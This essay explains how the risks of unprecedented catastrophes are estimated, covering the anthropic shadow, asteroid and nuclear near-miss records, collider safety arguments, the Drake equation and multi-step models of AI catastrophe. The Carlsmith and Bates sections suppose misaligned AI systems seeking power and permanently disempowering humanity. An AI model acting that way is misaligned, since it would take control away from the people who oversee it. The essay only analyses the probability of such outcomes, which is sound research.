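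People often explain the shadow by analogy to a fishing net. Someone whose net has six-inch holes catches only big fish, so they learn nothing about the small ones. Thomas points out that this reasoning works because the size of the holes is unrelated to what lives in the pond. Jack's case differs because he is more likely to be alive if eruptions are rare.

The calculation with the 550 planets correctly shows how few eruptions survivors will find if the rate is 50%, but Jack needs to know how probable a rate of 50% is, given what he has found. Suppose he has a record of 22 periods with two eruptions, neither of them fatal, and that an eruption is fatal 90% of the time. He wants to compare a rate of 50% per period with a rate of 1 in 11, the frequency he observes.

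- Start with survival alone. At a rate of 50%, people get through 22 periods about once in 500,000 tries. At 1 in 11, they manage it 15% of the time. Survival therefore favors the low rate by about 79,000 to 1.
- Now add the count. Among survivors, finding two eruptions in 22 periods is about 15 times more probable at the high rate, because survivors in the low-rate world usually find none. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
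- Together, the evidence favors the low rate by about 5,000 to 1.

Two heads in 22 coin tosses give the same ratio for the same two rates. According to Thomas, people who worry about the shadow have counted the factor of 15 but left out the factor of 79,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried to address this worry by modeling the time a species needs before it can date its own fossils. If a species can reach that step early by luck, their correction changes little, and the ceiling with a 10% likelihood moves from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 at worst. In a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science must have done so quickly, so their own fossil record would be short. The correction removes the bound only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. They reject that assumption because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more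 than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe. Thomas replies that no correction is needed even then, because correcting this way means assuming that humans survived long enough to become scientists, which is itself a large part of the evidence.

With enough planets, however, somebody will survive at almost any rate of catastrophe, so a person who counts only "somebody survived" as evidence learns nothing about the rate. Spiegel and Turner treated the origin of life in much the same way. In the discussion under Rose's (2024) forum post, also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Scott Alexander made the similar point that we live on a habitable planet although most planets are not habitable. A commenter called Trammell answered that Earth's long record is a good reason to think Earth is safe, even though it would be a bad reason to think other planets are. A forecast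 about Earth needs only the first inference.

If all planets share the same unknown rate, this answer does not apply, and the result depends on how people should reason about their own place among all observers, though the difference seems to be small. Suppose the risk per period is either 50% or 10%, with even odds between them, and we have survived one period. Ordinary updating lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%, while a full anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%. Trammell calculated that the two main theories of how to reason about our place among observers both give 36% when there is one planet. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that one of the theories gives 38.5% when there are two planets.

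Thomas seems to have the better argument, but for natural extinction the choice matters less than the literature suggests. For vacuum decay, estimating directly from the universe's 13.7-billion-year age gives an average time between events of at least 2 billion years at the 99.9% level, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 1.1 billion, a difference that affects nobody's plans.

### Many small asteroids and a few large ones

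The risk of a catastrophe is much easier to estimate when smaller events of the same kind also occur. No asteroid has ended a civilization, but smaller objects hit the Earth all the time. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay skeptical of most extinction estimates, treats asteroids as the exception because researchers can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to large ones.

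With that many events, the prior on the rate of small impacts hardly matters. The log-uniform and uniform priors gave completely different results for the dam, which had no recorded failures. But if observers record 1,000 impacts in *T* years, the log-uniform prior gives an average rate of 1,000/*T* and the uniform prior gives 1,001/*T*, a difference of 0.1%.

The next step is to find how the impact rate falls as asteroid size rises. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that an asteroid at least 1 km wide hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km wide about every 6 million years. So a fivefold increase in width makes impacts about 12 times rarer. If the same relation holds for larger asteroids, one at least 10 km wide should hit about every 17 million years.

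This extrapolation is an assumption, but other evidence can test it. If such impacts happen once every 17 million years, Earth should have had about four since the one at Chicxulub in Mexico 65 million years ago, around when the dinosaurs died out. But when Ćirković and colleagues plotted known craters by size and age, Chicxulub was the only clear outlier. Either erosion has hidden the others, or the largest asteroids are rarer than a straight extrapolation from two points implies. A better estimate would use many more points. Even so, someone who started out thinking that such impacts happen every thousand years, or every trillion, would have to change their mind.

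Telescope surveys also provide evidence about asteroid risk, and Ćirković and colleagues say that this evidence now matters more than craters do. A crater count gives the average rate of past impacts, while a survey of asteroids' orbits can show whether any of the asteroids it finds will hit the Earth. Asteroids at least 1 km wide hit the Earth once every 500,000 years on average, which gives a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Suppose that a survey has found 90% of these asteroids, and that none of those will hit in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 10% could then hit, so the chance falls to about 1 in 50,000. The anthropic shadow is no concern here either, since an asteroid that has not yet hit the Earth cannot have killed the people who would count it.

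The chance that a large impact would kill everyone is still uncertain, because nobody has observed how an industrial civilization copes with one. Some researchers think that an object 1 km wide would not cause a global catastrophe. For objects at least 5 km wide, the average chance of an impact is 1 in 60,000 per century. Someone who is certain that such an impact would cause extinction would estimate the extinction risk at 1 in 60,000 per century, while someone who gives it a 1% chance would estimate 1 in 6 million. Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred because of their priors, but both people now know that the risk is small. Before anyone counted craters, they did not know the impact rate or its limits.

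Supervolcanoes show what happens when the count is worse. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometers at one every 1.1 million years, and a more recent one at one every 17,000 years. If the recent estimate is right, humans have lived through about a dozen, and they would have had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of doing so if each had been as likely as not to kill everyone. Frequent eruptions would therefore be evidence that a typical one is survivable. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the 17,000-year figure exceeds their most cautious ceiling. It is slightly below it, since that ceiling is one in about 14,000.)

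### Twenty dangerous years without a war

Nobody can extrapolate the frequency of all-out nuclear war from smaller nuclear wars, because there have been too few of them. There have been nuclear crises, but people draw opposite conclusions from them. Some say the world has often come close to nuclear war, so one will eventually happen. Others reply that the world has been through many crises without a nuclear war, so crises must be less dangerous than they look.

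Suppose that historians label 20 of the 80 years since 1945 dangerous, meaning that a nuclear war could easily have started. (The number is invented.) The probability of getting through all 20 without a war is about one in a million if the chance of war in each was 50%, and 36% if it was 5%. The absence of a nuclear war therefore favors 5% over 50% by about 375,000 to 1. That is enough to outweigh almost anyone's prior in favor of 50%, so anyone who put the chance of war that high in each of those years was wrong.

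So near misses lower the estimated chance that a dangerous year ends in war. But the same 20 years show that dangerous years are common. By Laplace's rule of succession, 20 dangerous years out of 80 give a chance of 21/82, or about 26%, that next year will be dangerous. With no dangerous years, the chance would be 1/82, or about 1.2%. The estimated chance of war next year is the chance that the year is dangerous, which near misses raise, times the chance that a dangerous year ends in war, which they lower.

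The table shows the result for different numbers of dangerous years, none of which led to war. The middle column uses Laplace's rule for the chance of war in a dangerous year as well, so that chance starts at 50%. In the last column it starts at 1%, with one virtual success.

| Dangerous years out of 80 | Chance of war next year, starting at 50% per dangerous year | Starting at 1% per dangerous year |
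|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.91% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 1.16% | 0.21% |
| 80 | 1.20% | 0.55% |

In both columns, the estimated chance of war rises with the number of near misses. For someone who began by thinking that half of all dangerous years would end in war, 20 near misses less than double the estimate, because each one also shows that they were too pessimistic about crises. For someone who began at 1%, the estimate rises about seventeenfold. They already expected dangerous years to pass safely, so the near misses mainly raise their estimate of how often such years occur.

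The crises also bring the two people's estimates closer together. The estimates differ by a factor of 50 with no dangerous years on record, but by a factor of 5 to 6 with 20 such years. The near misses are therefore evidence about nuclear war, even though no such war has broken out between the powers involved.

Estimates of nuclear risk from past incidents are unreliable when one label covers events with very different risks. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If each of 20 dangerous years had had a one in three chance of war, the world would have had a 0.03% chance of avoiding one, so most of those years must have been safer than that. But 1962 may have been exceptional, and its peaceful end is only weak evidence against Kennedy's estimate, since a crisis with a one in three chance of war ends peacefully two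 times out of three. Averaging the Cuban crisis with a false alarm that an officer dismissed in ten minutes would misstate the risk of both.

Near misses also provide no evidence about whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of nuclear wars would. With Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of war, the chance of extinction in 1962 would then have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious ceiling for all natural causes. It is convincing that the nuclear risk was higher, but the 0.1% is a guess. At 0.001%, the nuclear risk that year would be below the ceiling for natural causes.

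### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some risks can be estimated only by calculation, because there are no survivors or near misses to count. Before physicists turned on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, critics worried that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had helped write a safety analysis, spoke at a conference in Oxford of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

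Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should adopt such a number as their own probability. A calculation gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Write *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument being sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose the risk of disaster calculated in a report is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's own figure. Once the calculated risk is far below one in a million, reducing it further, even to 10⁻⁴⁰, barely changes the total.

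Retraction rates offer one way to judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if people checked every journal as closely as the best ones. Physicists may be more careful, but they make mistakes too, even when a lot depends on the answer. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one kind of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats rock, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

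Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety paper for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, used an argument with about 30 steps to put the yearly risk from strange matter at under 2 in a billion. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, over a million times the reported risk.

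Ord and colleagues cite this accelerator as proof that experts make such mistakes. They say it had run for five years on a flawed safety argument before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument ignored the selection effect. If Thomas is right, the argument did not have that flaw, and Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was the mistake. Either way, capable people published an error about whether an experiment could destroy the world, so the example still supports Ord and colleagues' conclusion.

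The prior enters the formula as the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which is the probability someone would give without the argument. If a person's prior for an accelerator destroying the Earth is one in a million, and they give the safety argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, they should end up at about one in a billion. The argument can't reduce their estimate by more than a factor of a thousand, however small a probability of disaster it calculates. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 and gives the argument the same chance of being flawed ends at about 1 in 100,000, so the two people still differ by a factor of 10,000.

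Independent arguments can help narrow that gap, though better calculations will not close it. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that, if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. The arguments are probably less independent than that, since one deep mistake about gravity could affect them all. But the third relies on the survival of old stars, so it doesn't depend on the theory of how black holes evaporate.

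One objection is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel. This answer helps less with a new experiment when critics have proposed a mechanism and nobody knows what probability to give it if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues say it would be overly bold to put that probability below 0.15% without further argument, but 0.15% needs an argument too. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the underlying point that no model can supply the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is.

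The adjustment matters only for very small probabilities. If a sound argument gives a 10% chance of disaster, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong hardly changes it. For the same reason, model error is a poor defence of a high estimate. Doubts about an argument move the estimate towards whatever the person would have believed without it, which may be lower or higher.

### Toby Ord's estimates

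In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote both the survival paper and *Probing the Improbable*, estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He put it at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together, about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10 for unaligned artificial intelligence. He presented these as rough orders of magnitude and said that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

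The estimate of natural risk is based on humanity's survival record. It lies between the results for the uniform and log-uniform priors in the survival table, and close to what the lifespans of other hominin species imply. If the risk were 1 in 100 per century, the probability of humans surviving 2,000 centuries would be about two in a billion, so anyone proposing that figure would have to explain how they did. The record limits the risk of extinction more tightly than the risk of other existential catastrophes, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers. He also excludes naturally arising pandemics from the natural total, because travel and dense populations have changed them, and estimates their risk separately at 1 in 10,000.

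His figure for nuclear war rests partly on historical evidence and partly on judgment. Eighty years of crises constrain estimates of how likely a war is to start, but there is no similar record of how many people would survive one or whether they could rebuild.

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI is a judgment. No long record of survival limits how high it can be, because the systems he had in mind did not yet exist. The same is true of his 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made risks. Either number could still be right, but a margin of "three times too high or too low" looks too narrow for them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of almost 50, after months of trying to persuade one another. Ord's margin is about right for his estimate of natural risk, which rests mostly on the survival record, but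 he applied the same margin to AI.

In a 2024 talk looking back on the book, Ord said that climate change now seemed less dangerous and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised the chance of nuclear war. He described some changes that raised the risk from AI and others that lowered it.

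## Estimates made by multiplying uncertain steps

People often split an event nobody has seen into steps, guess a number for each step and multiply the guesses, as in the estimate of nuclear war from dangerous years. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but the product doesn't show how uncertain each guess was. Leaving out that uncertainty matters a great deal when estimating the number of alien civilizations and much less when estimating AI risk, although at least one estimate of AI risk has assumed otherwise.

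### The Drake equation

In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed a way to estimate *N*, the number of civilizations in our galaxy that we could detect:

*N* = *R* × *p* × *h* × *l* × *i* × *c* × *L*

*R* is the number of stars that form each year, *p* is the fraction of stars with planets, and *h* is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life starts on a fraction *l* of the habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction *i* of those, and a fraction *c* of the intelligent species become detectable. The product of these six factors is the number of new detectable civilizations per year. Multiplying it by *L*, the number of years each stays detectable, gives the number detectable at any one time. If one appears every century and stays detectable for 10,000 years, there are about 100 at any time.

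In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) collected dozens of published estimates of the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy. The estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and nearly two thirds are above 100. Yet nobody has found a civilization beyond Earth. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where they all were, and the conflict between high estimates and the absence of any detection became known as the Fermi paradox.

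Sandberg and colleagues think the Fermi paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. In their invented example, the chance that a civilization arises at a given star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying these guesses gives one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

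They then drew each factor at random from its range, multiplied the nine draws, and repeated this many times. The galaxy was empty in 21% of the runs. If one factor is 0.001, the product is a hundred times smaller than it would be with that factor at its best guess, and no other single factor can make up for that, because none can be more than double its best guess.

The average number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. But in the second calculation, half of the draws give fewer than about 9 civilizations. The average is still high because a few draws give very large numbers, with about one in fifty giving more than 1,000.

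### Seven real factors

For the actual equation, Sandberg and colleagues gave six of the factors log-uniform priors.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| New stars per year (*R*) | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets (*p*) | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system (*h*) | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of those where intelligence evolves (*i*) | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those we could detect (*c*) | 0.01 to 1 |
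| Years for which they stay detectable (*L*) | 100 to 10 billion |

They treated *l*, the fraction of habitable planets where life starts, differently. The expected number of times life starts on a planet is the rate per unit of volume, times the volume of suitable chemicals, times the time available. The time could be 10 million years or 10 billion, and the volume could be an ocean or a thin film near a hot spring. They say the range of volumes adds at least 20 orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

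The rate is far more uncertain than either, because life may have needed a long molecule to come together by chance. They compare this to a protein finding its folded shape by trying arrangements at random, which would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. Nobody knows whether the chemistry before life had a similar shortcut.

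Sandberg and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for *x*, the expected number of origins of life per planet. The median is one, and the standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. The fraction of planets where life starts, *l*, is 1 − e^(−*x*). Because the curve is so wide, *l* is probably close to 0 or close to 1, as with Haldane's bowl-shaped prior.

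If every factor takes its middle value, the equation gives about 2,000 civilizations. The simulation gives a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance that *N* is below 1, which the paper treats as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. (*N* is an expected number, so a galaxy with *N* just below 1 might not be empty, but accounting for this changes the answer by only about a percentage point.) The corresponding chance for the observable universe is 38%.

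### What comes from the literature and what from the prior

Sandberg and colleagues also ran a version that used published estimates of each factor instead of their own ranges. They picked one estimate per factor at random, multiplied the estimates together, and repeated this many times.

| Where the spread comes from | Median *N* | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
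| Published estimates, mixed at random | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own ranges | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

The 30% is the better supported of the two galaxy figures in that it relies on other people's guesses, though those guesses may be poor. Sandberg (2018), in a blog post also titled *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, responds to the "garbage in, garbage out" objection that the literature is probably biased towards optimism, since skeptics write fewer papers about aliens, and that even these optimistic guesses leave a good chance of an empty galaxy. This is a fair reply for the galaxy, but the 10% for the observable universe is much shakier. According to Sandberg, only five published estimates of *l* fall between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁵, and all the rest are above one in a thousand.

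The 38% comes almost entirely from the paper's prior on the origin of life. If we keep the paper's other ranges but make *l* log-uniform between 0.01 and 1, the chance that *N* is below 1 falls from 52% to about 20%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls to zero. The paper counts us as alone there only if *N* is below one in ten billion, and the lowest values of all seven factors now multiply to one in ten million.

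Lumina, a company that makes modeling software, rebuilt the calculation and got a 48% probability of an empty galaxy instead of 52%. It could not find the reason, even after looking at the original code. The two calculations probably used different units. Lumina's formula has a standard deviation of 50 powers of *e*, or about 22 orders of magnitude, whereas the standard deviation stated in the paper is 50 orders of magnitude. Lumina's value gives 48%, and the paper's gives 52%.

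The center of the bell curve matters more than its width. The curve is centered on one origin per planet, so half of it always lies above that value, and widening it could never raise the chance of an empty galaxy above about 55%. Sandberg and colleagues say it is highly unclear where the center should be and that they chose a value unfavorable to their argument. The paper also describes a second version, with separate ranges for rate, volume and time. Lumina's implementation of that version has its midpoint near one origin per 10⁷⁰ planets and gives an 84% chance of an empty galaxy. Lumina found both versions too extreme and tried milder assumptions about *l*, which gave chances of 17% and 23%.

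One objection is that this method is biased towards concluding that we are alone. A fraction can't be above 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so widening its range mostly adds low values. Even discovering that life might use several genetic systems could lower the estimate, if it made the modeler less certain and so widened the range. The equation also omits factors such as moons. If a system could have up to 100 habitable planets and moons, and *l* is between 0.01 and 1, the chance of an empty galaxy falls to about 12%.

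Another objection is that the prior on *l* doesn't account for how early life began on Earth. If Kipping's likelihood ratio of 13 is right and applies to other habitable planets, it would reduce the 52% to roughly 16%.

Even so, 12% and 16% are far larger than 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and nobody should be astonished by an observation they gave a one in eight chance. The paper shows that an empty galaxy is unsurprising, but the probability it gives for an empty universe mostly reflects a prior.

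### Counting the empty sky as evidence

All of these figures leave out the observation that we haven't detected any extraterrestrial civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues updated their prior on several versions of that observation.

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization at any of 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
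| No civilization using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Finding no signals from the thousand nearby stars we checked barely changes the estimate, because even a galaxy with thousands of civilizations would probably have none around those stars. The last row is different because a single early civilization that spread would have had time to settle the galaxy. Most estimates of how long that would take are around 10 million years, a small part of the galaxy's age.

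That row also relies most on the model. Lumina couldn't reproduce it, and it assumes that we would notice if someone had settled our part of the galaxy. Allowing for the chance that we would miss the signs weakens the evidence a lot, as it did with the dead beacons on Flight 447. If that chance is 50%, regardless of what is out there, the 99.6% falls to about 68%.

Sandberg and colleagues find little support for the idea that civilizations arise often but all destroy themselves before we can see them, which some people take as a warning about human extinction. In their model, seeing no other civilizations lowers the median of *L*, how long civilizations last, by about half at most. It lowers the median of *l*, the term for the origin of life, by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷. Of all the terms, *l* has the widest prior and changes most.

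This conclusion also depends on the prior. According to the paper, it can change if the uncertainty about the early steps spans fewer than seven orders of magnitude. Someone confident that life and intelligence arise easily should find the empty sky more worrying than the paper suggests.

### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

In a 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith split the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 into six steps: (1) people become able to build AI systems that can plan and act with great skill; (2) they have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned systems, which do what their builders intend, are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways; (5) this grows until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying his probabilities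 for these steps gave about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

Alex Bates applied the method from the Fermi paper to this model in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a philanthropic fund. The fund had put the risk at 15% if AGI is developed. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates asked them to assume that AGI would be invented and to estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps had happened.

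| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately tells AGI to do something catastrophic | 62.5% |
| AGI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to permanently disempower nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked directly for the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, the average answer was 23.2%, so the respondents were fairly consistent.

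Bates then created 5,000 simulated forecasts, each made by picking one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on. The risk was below 3% in just over half of these forecasts and 50% or more in about 5%. Their geometric mean, a kind of average that a few tiny values can greatly reduce, was 1.6%. Bates called this the best estimate of the risk and concluded that people who worry about AI had been overestimating it by almost a factor of ten.

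### Why the Fermi result does not carry over

Suppose each of six steps is either 10% or 90% likely, with equal odds, so each averages 50%. The table shows the product of the six probabilities.

| What we know about the steps | Mean | Median | Chance that the product is under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is exactly 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Each is 10% or 90%, independently | 1.6% | 0.07% | 89% |
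| All six are 10%, or all six are 90% | 27% | 0.0001% or 53% | 50% |

In the second row, a typical draw has three steps at 10% and three at 90%, which multiply to 0.07%. Nearly nine draws in ten are below 1%, so it is correct to say that we almost certainly live in a low-risk world. The chance of the catastrophe is still 1.6%, the same as in the first row, because the probability of a one-off event is the mean across all draws.

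Suppose that these six steps lead to a civilization, and that each step has the same unknown probability on all of a thousand planets. If every step has a probability of exactly 50%, the expected number of planets with civilizations is about 16, and the chance that none has one is about 1 in 7 million. If each step's probability is independently either 10% or 90%, with equal chance, the expected number is still about 16, but the chance of none is 48%. With only one planet, the chance of no civilization is 98.4% in both cases.

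The Fermi question is how often a large expected number turns out to be near zero, so spread alone can change the answer from impossible to likely. The AI question is about a single event on a single planet, so spread in the separate steps can change its probability only if the steps depend on one another. In the third row, that dependence raises the probability from 1.6% to 27%.

The third row could describe a disagreement between Anna, who gives every step 10%, and Ben, who gives every step 90%. Anna thinks the risk is one in a million, and Ben thinks it is 53%. An outsider who believes one of them is right but has no idea which should say 27%. Bates's method would instead create forecasters who agree with Anna about some steps and with Ben about others, though nobody holds those views. If Anna turned out to be wrong about the first few steps, the outsider should trust her less on the rest.

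In Bates's data, the plain average of the simulated forecasts was 9.6%. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the plain average of the products was 17.3%. Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubled the average because people who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others.

(The fall from 18.7% to 9.6% doesn't show that uncertainty lowers the risk either. Bates calculated the average for each step as a geometric mean of the odds, which gives extra weight to answers like 99%. If plain averages had gone into the multiplication, the result would have been close to 9.6% from the start.)

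It is reasonable to combine forecasts with a geometric mean of odds, since a plain average treats 99% and 99.99% as nearly the same opinion, but this argument applies only to the views of real forecasters. For the 42 real respondents, the geometric mean of odds gives 2.3% and the plain average gives 17.3%, so the choice of average affects the result here more than the simulation does.

### When multiplying best guesses is fine

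Multiplying single numbers gives the right answer if each number is conditional on the earlier steps. In the third row of the table, the first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, that is strong evidence that we are in the world where every step is 90% likely, so the second step has an 82% chance. The chance rises to 89% for the third step and about 90% for each of the last three. The product of all six numbers is 27%.

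An estimator can handle dependence without a simulation by imagining, at each step, that the earlier ones have happened and asking what else would probably be true in that case. If aligned systems have turned out to be much harder to build than misaligned ones, researchers were probably wrong about other things too, and their plans for containing a misaligned system may also be worse than they looked. Someone who answers 50% for six steps in a row probably hasn't considered how the earlier steps affect the later ones.

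Dependence between steps can also lower the estimated risk. If early failures make people cautious, companies may take the most care over what they deploy when alignment is hardest. For example, suppose the probability of each of two steps is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, so each averages 50%. The mean of their product is 9% if one is high whenever the other is low, 25% if they are independent, and 41% if they rise and fall together. Whether AI is closer to the first case or the last depends on companies and governments as well as software, and we can't tell from the spread of survey answers.

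A chain of steps also covers only one route to an outcome. The third step in Bates's survey excludes cases in which someone deliberately tells AGI to do something catastrophic, because the question was about out-of-control AI. Those cases have a probability of about 27% on the survey's averages, and some of them could end just as badly.

Although the 1.6% estimate doesn't hold up, Bates is right that finding out which kind of world we live in is valuable. If the risk is either negligible or above 50%, preparing for a moderate risk suits neither case. The essay sensibly suggests studying whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take control, since the answers do the most to distinguish its safe worlds from its dangerous ones.

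### Averaging over whole models

One way to keep the steps together is to write down several complete models of how AI might develop, work out the risk in each, and weight the results by how credible each model is. Suppose someone gives 10% to a model in which the risk is 50%, 30% to one in which it is 5%, and 60% to one in which it is 0.1%. The overall risk is

0.1 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.1% ≈ 6.6%

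About three quarters of the total comes from the model this person thinks is probably wrong. Giving a 10% chance to a model with a 50% risk makes the overall risk at least 5%, even if the risk is zero under every other model. Anyone who puts the overall risk at 1% has to give that model no more than a 2% chance of being right.

One reason to accept the weighted average is that we already reason this way elsewhere. If a doctor says there is a 10% chance that a lump is a cancer that kills half of its patients, we put the risk of dying from it at 5%, even though the lump is probably harmless. Ord and colleagues use the same formula to account for the chance that a safety argument is flawed.

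The objection to averaging is that people often choose the weights carelessly, which can make the average alarmingly high. Suppose an astronomer is asked for the chance that aliens will destroy the Earth this century. She has no idea, so she gives a 1% probability to each factor of ten between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1. Her median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but her mean is 1 in 230. She meant to express ignorance, but a newspaper could truthfully report that death by aliens is a serious risk by her estimate. The same method would give a similarly high estimate for any threat that nobody can disprove.

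The problem is her prior, though, not the averaging. As with other log-uniform priors, most of the mean comes from the top of the range, which here is the 1% she gave to a risk between 10% and 100%. If asked directly whether there was a 1% chance that the risk was that high, she would probably have said no. She should lower that weight and recalculate the mean. Reporting the median instead would hide the problem, since she could move half of her probability to zero without changing what she believes about the dangerous cases.

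People can also manipulate the weights by how they list the models. If someone lists three versions of the frightening model and one of the reassuring model, then gives all four equal weight, the frightening model gets three quarters of the total weight only because they listed it three times.

A 5% estimate that comes from a 10% credence in one model is also much less stable than one that comes from a long record. In the three-model example, if a month of reading lowered the first model's weight from 10% to 2% and the difference went to the third model, the overall risk would fall from 6.6% to 2.6%. If the reading instead raised the first model's weight to 30% and the difference came from the third model, the overall risk would rise to 16.5%.

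## Choosing past cases to compare with AI catastrophe

A reference class is a set of past cases whose frequency someone uses as the starting probability for a new case. The nine earlier accidents in which crews lost control at cruising altitude were a good reference class for the team looking for Flight 447. People could argue about which accidents belonged in it, but all nine were crashes.

No list of past cases includes an AI catastrophe or a human extinction, so anyone who estimates AI risk from past cases has to decide how records of other events apply to AI. A list of dangerous inventions contains no extinctions, so the estimate depends on the prior used to turn zero events into a probability. Many animal species have gone extinct, but an estimate based on them depends on how closely humans facing AI resemble mammoths facing humans. The choice of cases and the way they are applied to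 AI largely determine both estimates.

### A survey of possible classes

The fullest attempt to collect such classes is probably Zach Freitas-Groff's 2023 survey, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He looked for sets of events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to and recorded how often the events in each set led to extinction or something like it. Where he could, he converted the results into a risk over fifty years. He weighted the figures equally by default, but gave less weight to those that repeated one another and the most to the classes he found most informative. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes.

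His case for starting this way comes from research on forecasting. The best forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it, even when the base rate feels irrelevant. That is good advice, but it comes from studying questions whose answers people later learned, and those questions usually have comparable past cases.

The table shows four of his classes, with the risk over fifty years.

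| Class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a newly dominant species arrived | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Threatening inventions, with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with a serious defect | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

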